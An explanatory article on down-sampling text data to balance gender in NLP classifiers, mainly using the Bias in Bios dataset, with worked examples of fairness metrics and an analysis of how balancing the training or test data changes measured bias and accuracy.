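# Gender-balancing training data by down-sampling: effects on accuracy and on measured bias in NLP models

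## Gender imbalance in text data and how bias is measured

Down-sampling means removing examples from over-represented groups until chosen counts are equal, before training a machine-learning model. In natural language processing (NLP), the computing field that deals with human language, researchers apply it to collections of text that contain more men than women, or in which one gender mostly appears with certain labels. They hope that a model trained on the remaining text will work about equally well for both genders. Whether this is worth the loss of text depends on what was imbalanced in the original data and on which of several bias measures the researchers use afterwards.

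### Two kinds of imbalance

A dataset can simply hold fewer examples of one gender. Gender can also be correlated with the label, meaning the answer that the model has to predict. People often treat these as one problem, but a dataset can have either without the other. Take 2,000 invented biographies, each with an occupation as its label:

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 900 | 100 | 90% |
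| Surgeons | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The totals are equal, and yet 90% of the nurses are women. A model could label 90% of these biographies correctly from gender alone, by answering "nurse" for every woman and "surgeon" for every man, and nothing in ordinary training discourages that. Overall balancing, which makes the total number of examples equal for each gender, would remove nothing here. Within-label balancing, which makes the genders equal in number inside every label, would shrink the two large cells to 100 biographies each. (A cell is all the examples that share one label and one gender, such as female surgeons.)

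Suppose instead that men make up 70% of the nurses and 70% of the surgeons. Gender then does not predict occupation, so the data does not link women to nursing. But the model has fewer than half as many biographies of women as of men to learn from, so it may handle women's texts worse.

### Bias in Bios

Most of the evidence on down-sampling for gender comes from one dataset, *Bias in Bios*. To build it, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They kept 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and took each person's gender from the pronouns. The task is to predict the occupation from the text that follows the opening sentence.

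The dataset is much like the invented table. The sample used in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) is close to even overall, at 46.1% women, but the share varies widely by occupation. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) count 90.84% women among the nurses, 14.82% among the surgeons and 9.69% among the rappers. Women are 84.88% of the paralegals and 38.29% of the attorneys, two jobs that share much of their vocabulary. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses that pair as a test case for shortcuts, which are features a model can rely on instead of the content that should decide the answer.

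De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict occupations from the biographies. One used a bag of words (a record of which words occur), one used averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings), and one was a recurrent neural network, which processes words in order. For each occupation, they computed the true positive rate (TPR) gap, which is the share of women in that occupation whom the classifier identified correctly minus the same share for men. The gap correlated with the share of women in the occupation at 0.85, 0.86 and 0.82 for the three classifiers. They identified a larger share of women than men correctly in occupations where women were the majority, and a smaller share where women were the minority.

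One remedy is scrubbing, which deletes explicit gender words from the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "ms". Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps narrowed, but the correlations only fell to 0.74, 0.71 and 0.74. They showed that gender could still be predicted from the scrubbed text by training separate classifiers on 1,000 biographies per gender from each of 21 occupations, a balance that prevented occupation from being a clue. The classifiers were right 65.5% of the time with the bag of words and 68.2% with the neural network, against 50% for chance. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" contributed most. These words act as proxies, which are features correlated with a person's gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently, or may specialise differently within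 an occupation.

### How a gap compounds an imbalance

A TPR gap that follows the existing share of women pushes that share further from even. Write $\pi_{g,y}$ for the share of gender $g$ in occupation $y$. By Bayes' theorem, the share of that gender among the people whom the classifier correctly recognises is

$$P(G=g \mid Y=\hat{Y}=y) = \frac{\pi_{g,y}\,\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y}}{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y)},$$

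where $G$ is gender, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one. If the minority gender also has the lower TPR, the fraction comes out below $\pi_{g,y}$. In the test data of De-Arteaga and colleagues 14.6% of surgeons were women. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it found. A recruiter who drew up a shortlist this way would start with a pool more male than the profession.

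De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated ten rounds in which the people recognised in one round became the candidate pool for the next, and the imbalance grew. The simulation assumes that the gap changes linearly with the share of women, following a fitted line, and that nobody joins the pool from outside. It illustrates how an imbalance can compound, but it is a poor guide to how fast any real profession would change.

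Gender gaps can also widen in the early rounds when a language model trains repeatedly on its own text, but they don't keep widening in every set-up. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 of the biographies, then had it generate new ones and train on those for five rounds. They tested whether it could pick a person's occupation from two related options. When each generated biography continued the opening words of a real one, the score for gender gaps rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.5, while accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

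### Encoder, classification layer and fine-tuning

Most later experiments on the dataset start from a language model already trained on a large body of general text. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) uses one called RoBERTa. In its classifier, an encoder turns a biography into a list of numbers, and a classification layer turns those numbers into a probability for each occupation. Fine-tuning trains the language model further on data for one task, here biographies with their occupations, and normally changes both parts of the classifier. A researcher can also freeze the encoder and train only the classification layer. The measures below use only the final output, so they cannot show which part contains a bias.

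### Gaps between genders

Suppose that a classifier makes these predictions on the 2,000 invented biographies:

| True occupation | Gender | Predicted nurse | Predicted surgeon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Women | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Surgeon | Men | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Nurse | Women | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Nurse | Men | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The true positive rate and its gap are

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=g,\, Y=y), \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_y = \mathrm{TPR}_{F,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{M,y}.$$

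For surgeons, the TPR is 60/100 = 0.60 for women and 810/900 = 0.90 for men, a gap of −0.30. For nurses, the gap is 0.95 − 0.70 = +0.25. Plain accuracy would not show these gaps. The classifier labels 91.5% of the women and 88% of the men correctly, which looks like a slight advantage for women, even though it misses four in ten female surgeons.

With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, and researchers condense them in different ways. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, take the root mean square over the set of labels $C$:

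$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} \mathrm{Gap}_y^2}.$$

Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, which Romanov and colleagues most wanted to reduce. In the example, the result is 0.28. Proskurina and colleagues also average the squares but don't take the root, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Romanov's. Orgad and colleagues add up the absolute gaps, $\sum_{y}|\mathrm{Gap}_y|$, which gives 0.55 here. This sum grows with the number of labels. Over 28 occupations, a sum of 2.8 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

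The gap-share correlation is the Pearson correlation, across labels, between the gap and the share of women:

$$r = \mathrm{corr}_{y}\left(\mathrm{Gap}_y,\ \pi_{F,y}\right).$$

Orgad and colleagues take the shares from the training data before balancing, because within-label balancing would make every share 50% and leave no variation to correlate with. A value of $r$ near 1 means that the model's errors closely follow the original imbalance. It does not measure the size of those errors, so halving every gap would leave $r$ unchanged. A method can therefore reduce the sum of the gaps without changing the correlation, or the reverse, and a paper that reports only one of these measures gives an incomplete result.

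Two further gaps concern wrong positive answers. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people outside an occupation whom the classifier nonetheless puts in it, $P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=g, Y\neq y)$. For surgeons that is 45/900 = 5% of the female nurses and 30/100 = 30% of the male ones. Precision starts from the prediction instead:

$$\mathrm{Precision}_{g,y} = P(Y=y \mid G=g,\ \hat{Y}=y).$$

The classifier labels 105 women as surgeons, and 60 of them (57%) are surgeons. It also labels 840 men as surgeons, and 810 of them (96%) are. The precision gap, again women minus men, is −0.39.

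### Fairness criteria

The TPR gap is closely related to a definition of fairness from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For a yes-or-no prediction in which 1 is the desirable outcome, equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=F, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=M, Y=1).$$

Equalized odds is stricter because it requires the same equality for $Y=0$ as well, so the false positive rates must also match. Hardt and colleagues proposed both criteria as replacements for demographic parity, under which each group must receive positive predictions at the same rate regardless of the true labels. They objected that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. In the invented data, for example, a perfect classifier would label 90% of the men and 10% of the women as surgeons, which violates demographic parity.

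Three more general criteria cover any number of labels. Here $R$ stands for the model's output, and $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of".

| Criterion | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | $R \perp G$ | Women and men receive the same distribution of predictions |
| Separation | $R \perp G \mid Y$ | The same holds among people who share a true label |
| Sufficiency | $Y \perp G \mid R$ | Among people who receive the same prediction, true labels are distributed alike for women and men |

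Independence generalises demographic parity, separation generalises equalized odds, and sufficiency is the counterpart of equal precision. Orgad and colleagues score each criterion by summing distances between distributions, such as the distance between the predictions for female teachers and those for all teachers. A score of zero means that the criterion holds. They use Kullback–Leibler divergence for independence and separation but Wasserstein distance for sufficiency, so a sufficiency score of 9 and a separation score of 0.3 do not indicate a thirtyfold difference in bias.

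An imperfect classifier generally cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency when gender and label are correlated. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of surgeons and mislabels 10% of nurses as surgeons, with the same error rates for both genders. On the invented data, it would label 180 women as surgeons, 90 of them correctly, and 820 men, 810 of them correctly. Its precision would be 50% for women and 99% for men, entirely because surgeons make up a smaller share of the women in the test data than of the men.

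### Where the gender labels come from

Every formula above assumes that $G$ is known, so researchers must first determine it. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the pronouns in biographies. They regard these as likely self-identified, because people usually write such biographies themselves or have someone who knows them do it, though they cannot be sure who wrote any given one. Romanov and colleagues used first names and US records of baby names, calling a name male if more than half of the babies who received it were boys. For 98% of the names, the proportion of boys was above 0.7 or below 0.3, so the method is usually clear-cut, but it can go wrong for a woman called Alex. Romanov and colleagues say that gender should come from the person in question, but web-scale text rarely includes that information.

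Orgad and colleagues note that a gender label may describe the subject of a text, its author, or someone mentioned in it. In Bias in Bios, it describes the subject. In speeches or reviews, it would more naturally describe the speaker or writer. The distinction matters because a dataset with equal numbers of male and female subjects can still have mostly male authors.

Nearly all of this work uses two genders. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that the binary model "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions", and Orgad and colleagues call it a major limitation of their own study. Part of the reason is that the reference data are also binary. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses two categories because the US employment statistics it compares models with have only two. Pronouns are also an imperfect guide to gender because, as *Welcome to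 the Modern World of Pronouns* (2022) points out, grammatical gender differs from self-identified gender. Language models handle singular "they" and newer pronouns less accurately than "he" and "she", according to *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), partly because those pronouns are scarce in training data. Down-sampling to equal numbers of women and men adds no examples of these pronouns, and none of the gaps defined here measures these errors.

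## How down-sampling works and how much data it removes

Once every text has a label and a gender, down-sampling takes a few lines of code. How much data it removes depends mostly on which counts the researcher makes equal. On Bias in Bios, that choice can leave 237,000 training biographies or 5,000.

### The procedure

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, set out the procedure for joint balancing, which makes every cell the same size. The same steps work for other targets:

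1. Count the cells. Write $n_{y,g}$ for the number of texts with label $y$ and gender $g$.
2. Choose which counts must be equal, such as the totals for each gender or the two genders inside each label.
3. Set a target size $m_{y,g}$ for each cell, no larger than $n_{y,g}$.
4. Draw $m_{y,g}$ texts at random from each cell, without replacement, so that no text appears twice.
5. Merge the drawn texts into one training set and train the model on it as usual.

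Down-sampling selects texts without regard to their content, although some other methods choose more carefully what to remove. Because down-sampling only removes texts, the smallest cells limit how many can stay in the others.

### Targets for the counts

The table shows how many of 7,700 invented biographies of professors, nurses and surgeons are left in each cell after down-sampling to each of five targets. For overall balancing, it gives the expected split of the men between occupations, because the actual split varies a little with the random draw.

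| Target | Professors (men / women) | Nurses (men / women) | Surgeons (men / women) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 3,300 / 2,700 | 90 / 910 | 600 / 100 | 7,700 |
| Overall balancing | 3,068 / 2,700 | 84 / 910 | 558 / 100 | 7,420 |
| Ratio of genders capped at 2 | 3,300 / 2,700 | 90 / 180 | 200 / 100 | 6,570 |
| Within-label truncation | 2,700 / 2,700 | 90 / 90 | 100 / 100 | 5,780 |
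| Within-label, keeping label proportions | 540 / 540 | 90 / 90 | 63 / 63 | 1,386 |
| Joint balancing | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 540 |

**Overall balancing** cuts the larger gender to the size of the smaller one. With $n_{*,g}$ for all the texts of gender $g$, the condition is

$$\sum_y m_{y,g} = \min(n_{*,F},\, n_{*,M}) \quad \text{for both genders.}$$

There are 3,990 men and 3,710 women here, so down-sampling removes 280 men. The draw removes about 7% of the men from every occupation, including nursing, where men were already scarce, so women's share of the nurses rises from 91% to nearly 92%.

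**Within-label truncation** is the simplest form of within-label balancing. It cuts the larger gender in each label to the size of the smaller:

$$m_{y,g} = \min(n_{y,F},\, n_{y,M}).$$

Gender no longer predicts occupation, and three quarters of the data remains, but the relative sizes of the occupations have changed. Professors were already nearly gender-balanced, so they lose only a tenth of their biographies and grow from 78% of the data to 93%, while nurses shrink from 13% to 3%. A model trained on this set is more likely to answer "professor" when a biography is unclear, so truncation can make it worse at recognising nurses of either gender.

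In a yes-or-no task, one option is to balance the genders only among people with the desirable outcome. Han, Baldwin and Cohn propose this for equal opportunity, a fairness criterion that concerns only those people. When there are many occupations, they treat each one in turn as the desirable outcome, which amounts to within-label balancing for every occupation.

**Within-label balancing that keeps label proportions** avoids the shift towards professors, at a high price. Every label must keep the same fraction $k$ of its texts, half of them from each gender. A label with $n_{y,*}$ texts can supply at most twice its smaller cell, so

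$$k = \min_y \frac{2\min(n_{y,F},\, n_{y,M})}{n_{y,*}}, \qquad m_{y,g} = \frac{k\, n_{y,*}}{2}.$$

The professors alone would allow $k = 0.90$ and the surgeons 0.29, but the nurses allow only 180/1,000 = 0.18. The most imbalanced label limits $k$ for all the others. Because there are only 90 male nurses, the procedure removes 2,160 female professors who could have stayed if only the professors were being balanced.

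**Joint balancing** makes both the genders and the labels equal. Every cell shrinks to the smallest cell in the whole dataset:

$$m_{y,g} = \min_{y',g'} n_{y',g'}.$$

With $|C|$ labels, the training set's total size is $2|C|$ times that number, here 6 × 90 = 540, however much data the other cells hold.

The name "joint balancing" has a broader meaning in Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They define the jointly balanced distribution by multiplying the original one by

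$$\frac{P(Y)\,P(G)}{P(Y,G)}.$$

This makes label and gender independent without changing the overall share of each label or gender. Making every label-gender cell the same size also makes them independent, but it changes those shares. Down-sampling the invented data to match the formula exactly would leave about 1,337 biographies, 52% of them about men and 78% about professors. Schrouff and colleagues point out that balancing only the genders, or only the labels, does not make label and gender independent.

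### Looser targets

Exact equality is not compulsory. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, cap the ratio of men to women in every label at a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \le \frac{n_{y,M}}{n_{y,F}} \le \alpha.$$

The paper's inequalities are strict, but its sets for $\alpha = 1$ have equal counts. A cap of 2 leaves 6,570 of the invented biographies. The professors already meet the cap, so none of their biographies are removed. The gender ratio falls from about ten to one among nurses and six to one among surgeons to two to one in both groups.

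Wang and colleagues worked with two photograph datasets, and the amount of data a stricter cap removed depended on how the images were labelled. Each imSitu image has one label, an activity such as cooking, so they could simply sample from the over-represented gender. A COCO image can have several labelled objects, and removing it to balance one object changes the counts for the other objects in it. For COCO, they went through the objects one at a time, removing images until every object met the cap.

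| Cap on the ratio | COCO training images | imSitu training images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22,826 | 24,301 |
| 3 | 17,474 | 21,143 |
| 2 | 15,473 | 19,149 |
| 1 | 6,156 | 14,684 |

Going from a cap of 2 to exact equality removed 60% of the remaining COCO images, compared with 23% for imSitu. Texts with several labels, such as news articles tagged with more than one topic, would present the same difficulty.

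Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, move part of the way towards balance instead. For within-label balancing, their rule amounts to

$$P'(g \mid y) = (1-\lambda)\,P(g \mid y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

If women are 90% of the nurses, $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers their share to 70% and $\lambda = 1$ lowers it to 50%. Values above 1 reverse the imbalance, so $\lambda = 2$ lowers their share to 10%. Han, Shen and colleagues sampled these sets with replacement, so the same biography could appear more than once, unlike in ordinary down-sampling.

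### Training sizes on Bias in Bios

Han, Baldwin and Cohn tried three balancing targets on Bias in Bios. They started from about 257,000 training biographies and report 237,000 after overall balancing, 37,000 after within-label balancing and 5,000 after joint balancing. Readers can check these sizes against the counts of men and women in each occupation that Han, Shen and colleagues list for a training set of 257,478.

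| Target | Reported size | Size calculated from the counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 257,000 | 257,478 |
| Overall balancing | 237,000 | 237,396 |
| Within-label truncation | not used | 192,158 |
| Within-label, keeping label proportions | 37,000 | about 36,700 |
| Joint balancing | 5,000 | 4,928 |

So plain truncation cannot have produced the 37,000, since it would have left five times as many biographies. The number fits the variant that keeps the occupations in proportion. Han, Baldwin and Cohn do not spell out the step for within-label balancing, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one. Their training objective gives each occupation its original weight, $n_{y,*}/n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. All three also worked on *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, which describes the same method as preserving the "original target class ratio".

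Other descriptions distinguish the two variants less clearly. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), who present the accompanying code library in *fairlib*, summarise within-label balancing as down-sampling the majority group within each class, which could mean either variant. In an appendix, Han, Baldwin and Cohn treat the rule of Wang and colleagues as equivalent to their own objective, but the two agree only if the labels keep their proportions, which truncation does not ensure. A reader who sees "balanced within each class" in a paper therefore has to check the dataset sizes to know which variant was used.

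On these counts, dietitians set the limit. Only 183 of the 2,567 are men, so a balanced sample can keep at most 366 dietitians, or 14.3%, and every other occupation is cut to the same share. About 5,470 of the 34,618 female professors remain. Dropping dietitians from the task would raise the total to roughly 46,700 biographies, and nurses would then set the limit. Joint balancing is limited by the 88 female rappers, because it depends on the smallest combination of occupation and gender rather than the most imbalanced occupation. With 88 biographies for each of the 56 combinations, it keeps 4,928.

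In the extreme case, a cell is empty. If a dataset had no male dietitians, for example, truncation would remove all the dietitians, while joint balancing would remove the whole dataset, as would within-label balancing that keeps label proportions. Han, Shen and colleagues came close to this when they predicted how positive Facebook posts were, with the author's gender as the group. They sorted the ratings into ranges to balance the genders within each one, but the groups were so uneven that the down-sampled model's predictions had zero correlation with the human ratings.

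Balancing more attributes at once makes small cells more likely, because the same biographies are split among more cells. With 28 occupations, gender alone gives 56 cells, while three two-valued attributes would give 224.

### Validation data

Researchers use validation data, kept separate from the training data, to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Balancing the training set does not balance the validation set. De-Arteaga and colleagues split the original biographies into 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing, and kept the occupations in proportion across the three. In LabHC's copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the three parts have similar distributions of both occupation and gender. A researcher who balances only the training part will therefore choose settings using validation data in which most nurses are still women.

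Choosing a model by its accuracy on unbalanced validation data can favour the more biased model, because a model that uses gender as a clue may score higher than one that doesn't. Wang and colleagues kept the original validation and test sets. Han, Baldwin and Cohn tuned the standard model for accuracy, but tuned the balanced models for the smallest gender gap among settings above an accuracy threshold. Part of any improvement in the gap could therefore come from this choice of settings and not from the balanced data.

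Balancing the validation set as well would leave very little data. At the training set's proportions, the original validation set of 39,635 biographies would contain about 14 female rappers, and joint balancing would cut it to fewer than 800 biographies. Misclassifying one female rapper would then change the true positive rate for female rappers by about seven percentage points. Keeping the whole validation set and averaging accuracy over occupation-gender cells would discard no data, but the estimate for female rappers would still rest on about 14 people.

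### The random draw

Repeating the experiment with a new random seed can change which texts remain after down-sampling, as well as the training itself, such as the model's starting values. Han, Baldwin and Cohn average five runs with different seeds, but don't say whether each run drew a new subset. If all five used the same subset, the spread of their results would leave out any variation due to which texts were kept.

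Under joint balancing, the random draw matters a great deal for large cells. Each draw takes 88 of the 42,130 male professors, and two independent draws will usually have none in common. The female rappers are the same 88 people every time. Redrawing the subset therefore shows how much the results depend on which professors remain, but not how much they depend on which rappers were found on the web. Variation between seeds will tend to understate the uncertainty for the smallest cells, where the gender gap is often of most interest.

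### A control set of the same size

Down-sampling changes the balance of the data and its size at the same time. In the experiments of Han, Baldwin and Cohn, accuracy dropped as the down-sampled sets got smaller, but they did not train a model on 37,000 unbalanced biographies. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of balance from the effect of losing 220,000 texts. A control set can, if it is as small as the balanced set but keeps the original imbalance. For any score $S$, such as accuracy or a gender gap,

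$$S_{\text{balanced}} - S_{\text{full}} = (S_{\text{balanced}} - S_{\text{control}}) + (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{full}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the balance at a fixed size, and the second is the effect of having less data.

The control should match the size of each label, not just the total. For the truncated set of 5,780 invented biographies, a suitable control has these counts:

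| | Balanced (men / women) | Control (men / women) |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 2,700 / 2,700 | 2,970 / 2,430 |
| Nurses | 90 / 90 | 16 / 164 |
| Surgeons | 100 / 100 | 171 / 29 |

A random sample of 5,780 from the original data would be 78% professors, compared with 93% in the balanced set. Any difference between models trained on the two sets could come from the mix of occupations as easily as from the gender balance.

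Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, built a balanced set and an unbalanced control from 217,197 of the biographies. For the balanced set, they removed biographies of the larger gender in each occupation. For the control, they removed biographies of both genders, keeping the original imbalance while matching the balanced set's size and proportions of occupations. They fine-tuned the language model BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, on 70% of each set. The average gap between genders, on a measure based on equalized odds, was 0.42 with the unbalanced data and 0.13 with the balanced data, a difference that the amount of data cannot explain because the two sets were the same size.

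The control shows which mix is better for a fixed number of texts, but deciding whether to discard texts also requires a comparison with a model trained on all of them. In the invented example, the balanced set has 100 female surgeons and the control has 29, so a model trained on the balanced set might do better on female surgeons simply because it saw more of them. The full dataset has the same 100 female surgeons, and down-sampling only removes men from it.

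## Balancing the test data changes the measured bias

Unlike balancing the training data, balancing the test data does not change the model, but it can raise, lower or even reverse the measured bias, depending on the measure.

### One classifier, three test sets

Orgad and Belinkov fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the unbalanced training data from Bias in Bios. They scored the classifier on the original test data and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. They made one version by removing biographies of the more common gender in each occupation (down-sampling) and the other by repeating biographies of the less common one (oversampling).

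| Measure | Original | Down-sampled | Oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR gap, sum | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.41 |
| FPR gap, correlation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.89* | −0.80 |
| Precision gap, sum | 1.87 | 3.69* | 2.59* |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.35* | 0.23* |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 9.15* | 0.74* |
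| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01* | 0.01* |

The correlations are gap-share correlations, and the sums are of the absolute gaps over the 28 occupations. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the original test set.

The choice of test set hardly affects the results for TPR gaps, so a researcher who reported only those would miss its effect on other metrics. For precision, the correlation changes from strongly positive to strongly negative. On sufficiency, the classifier looks almost five times as biased when the test set is balanced by down-sampling, and less than half as biased when it is balanced by oversampling.

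### Why precision changes and TPR does not

Take an invented test set of 10,000 men, of whom 850 are surgeons, and 10,000 women, of whom 150 are. Suppose that a classifier treats the genders identically, with a TPR of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.01 for both. These are the expected results:

| | Surgeons recognised | Others labelled as surgeons | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 120 of 150 | 98.5 of 9,850 | 0.55 |
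| Men | 680 of 850 | 91.5 of 9,150 | 0.88 |
| Men, with male surgeons cut to 150 | 120 of 150 | 91.5 of 9,150 | 0.57 |

Equal error rates again leave a precision gap, here of 33 percentage points. Removing 700 male surgeons reduces it to two points, and those two points remain only because the test set has more women than men in other occupations. In general, if $s_{g,y}$ is the share of gender $g$'s biographies that belong to occupation $y$,

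$$\mathrm{Precision}_{g,y} = \frac{s_{g,y}\,\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y}}{s_{g,y}\,\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} + (1-s_{g,y})\,\mathrm{FPR}_{g,y}}.$$

Balancing changes $s_{g,y}$, so it changes precision even if both error rates stay fixed.

TPR, by contrast, uses only the people in one cell. If the classifier recognises 80% of 850 male surgeons, it will on average recognise 80% of a random 150 of them. The false positive rate is slightly less stable because it averages over all the other occupations. Removing many nurses and few physicians changes that average if physicians are mistaken for surgeons more often than nurses are.

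Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, found the same contrast without using a classifier. They listed all of the more than 553 million possible tables of results for 56 people in two groups and calculated six fairness measures for each table. Changing the relative size of the groups altered the distribution of precision gaps but not that of TPR gaps, apart from cases where the TPR gap was undefined. Changing the share of positive labels altered both distributions. They counted all tables as equally likely, so the result describes the measures and gives little indication of how large the effect would be for a real classifier.

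Unequal numbers explain why a precision gap can appear or vanish. For the change of sign, the classifier must also make different errors for women and men. The invented classifier for 2,000 nurses and surgeons, introduced with the definitions of the gaps, does so: it mislabels 40% of female surgeons as nurses but only 10% of male ones. Down-sampling its test set to 100 people per cell gives these expected gaps, women minus men:

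| Occupation | TPR gap, either test set | Precision gap, original | Precision gap, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (90% women) | +0.25 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| Surgeon (10% women) | −0.30 | −0.39 | +0.17 |

In the original test set, most women the classifier labels as nurses are nurses, because there are 900 female nurses and 100 female surgeons. The balanced set has 100 of each, so the 40 female surgeons labelled as nurses lower precision considerably. Orgad and Belinkov explain their reversed correlation in the same way. The classifier assigns women to mostly female occupations too readily, but these errors are harder to see in the original test set because so many women there do have those occupations.

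### Separation, sufficiency and independence

As with demographic parity, even a perfect classifier scores badly on independence when women and men have different occupations. The same classifier would score zero if every occupation in the test set had equal numbers of women and men. Most of the fall from 0.14 to 0.01 is therefore probably due to balancing the test set.

The fall in separation is more surprising, because separation compares people who share an occupation. It probably falls because each gender's predictions are compared with the predictions for everyone in the occupation, and balancing changes that overall distribution. When 90% of nurses are women, the overall distribution is close to the women's and far from the men's. Balancing moves it halfway between them. For the nurses in the invented example, the two Kullback–Leibler divergences add up to 0.23 on the original data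 and 0.12 on the balanced data, although the classifier treats each gender the same way in both. This explains the direction of the change but not its size, since the score in the experiment fell by a factor of more than six.

Sufficiency moved in opposite directions on the two balanced sets, and Orgad and Belinkov do not explain why. The sets differ in their mix of occupations. If down-sampling cuts each occupation to twice the size of its smaller gender group and oversampling expands it to twice the size of its larger one, the ratio of nurses to professors is about eight times as high in the oversampled set as in the down-sampled one. A professor mislabelled as a nurse then distorts the figures for nurses much less in the oversampled set. Down-sampling also bases each estimate on fewer people, which can inflate a sum of distances.

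### A toxicity score with the same weakness

*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem with comments that mention identity groups. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Pinned AUC is the AUC calculated on an equal mix of comments that mention one group and comments drawn from the whole test set. A low value is meant to indicate bias against that group.

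Researchers used a test set of 77,000 artificial comments, in which half the comments containing each identity term were toxic. From the 1,514 comments containing "gay", they randomly removed half of the harmless ones, leaving 1,136. Over 100 repetitions, the average Pinned AUC of an early toxicity model rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The model was known to rate harmless comments containing "gay" as toxic, and the test set now had fewer of them for it to misclassify. A later version, trained to reduce this bias, rose only from 0.96 to 0.97, so the measured benefit of that training shrank from 0.09 to 0.06.

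Borkan and colleagues addressed this by changing the measure, since real comments rarely have equal proportions of toxic and harmless text for every group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) splits the comparison into separate AUCs, one of which compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments from the background data. Like TPR, each AUC keeps the same expected value when the numbers of toxic and harmless comments change.

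### What down-sampling costs in noise

If a classifier recognises a share $p$ of each gender in an occupation, the standard error of the TPR gap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_F} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n_M}},$$

where $n_F$ and $n_M$ are the numbers of women and men tested. With $p = 0.8$, 500 men and 50 women, it is about 0.059. Cutting the men to 50 raises it to 0.080, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 12 percentage points to 16. For the TPR gap there is nothing to gain in return, because random removal does not change its expected value.

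Keeping all the men doesn't help much either, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 women. Even an unlimited number of men would only lower the standard error to 0.057. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that broad group representation matters at least as much in test data as in training data. In its case study of juvenile reoffending, some groups were too small to support any confident statement about fairness.

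*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) provides formulas for planning how many people to include in an audit. By the standard calculation for two proportions, an audit needs about 250 people of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap around a true positive rate of 0.8, but the original Bias in Bios test data contains about 34 female rappers.

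Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, gave a more pessimistic estimate for WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that test whether a model uses gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. To claim bias with 95% confidence from a five-point difference in accuracy, a researcher would need at least 11,903 sentences. WinoBias could support such a claim only for differences of 9.75 points or more. These figures are cautious because they rest on a bound that holds for any distribution and assume the largest possible variance. Under the usual normal approximation, with accuracy near 80%, about 1,000 sentences would be enough for a five-point difference. Ethayarajh also found that, for a fixed sample size, the margin of error narrows as the smaller group's share grows. That is a reason to collect balanced test data, but not necessarily to down-sample, which shrinks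 the sample.

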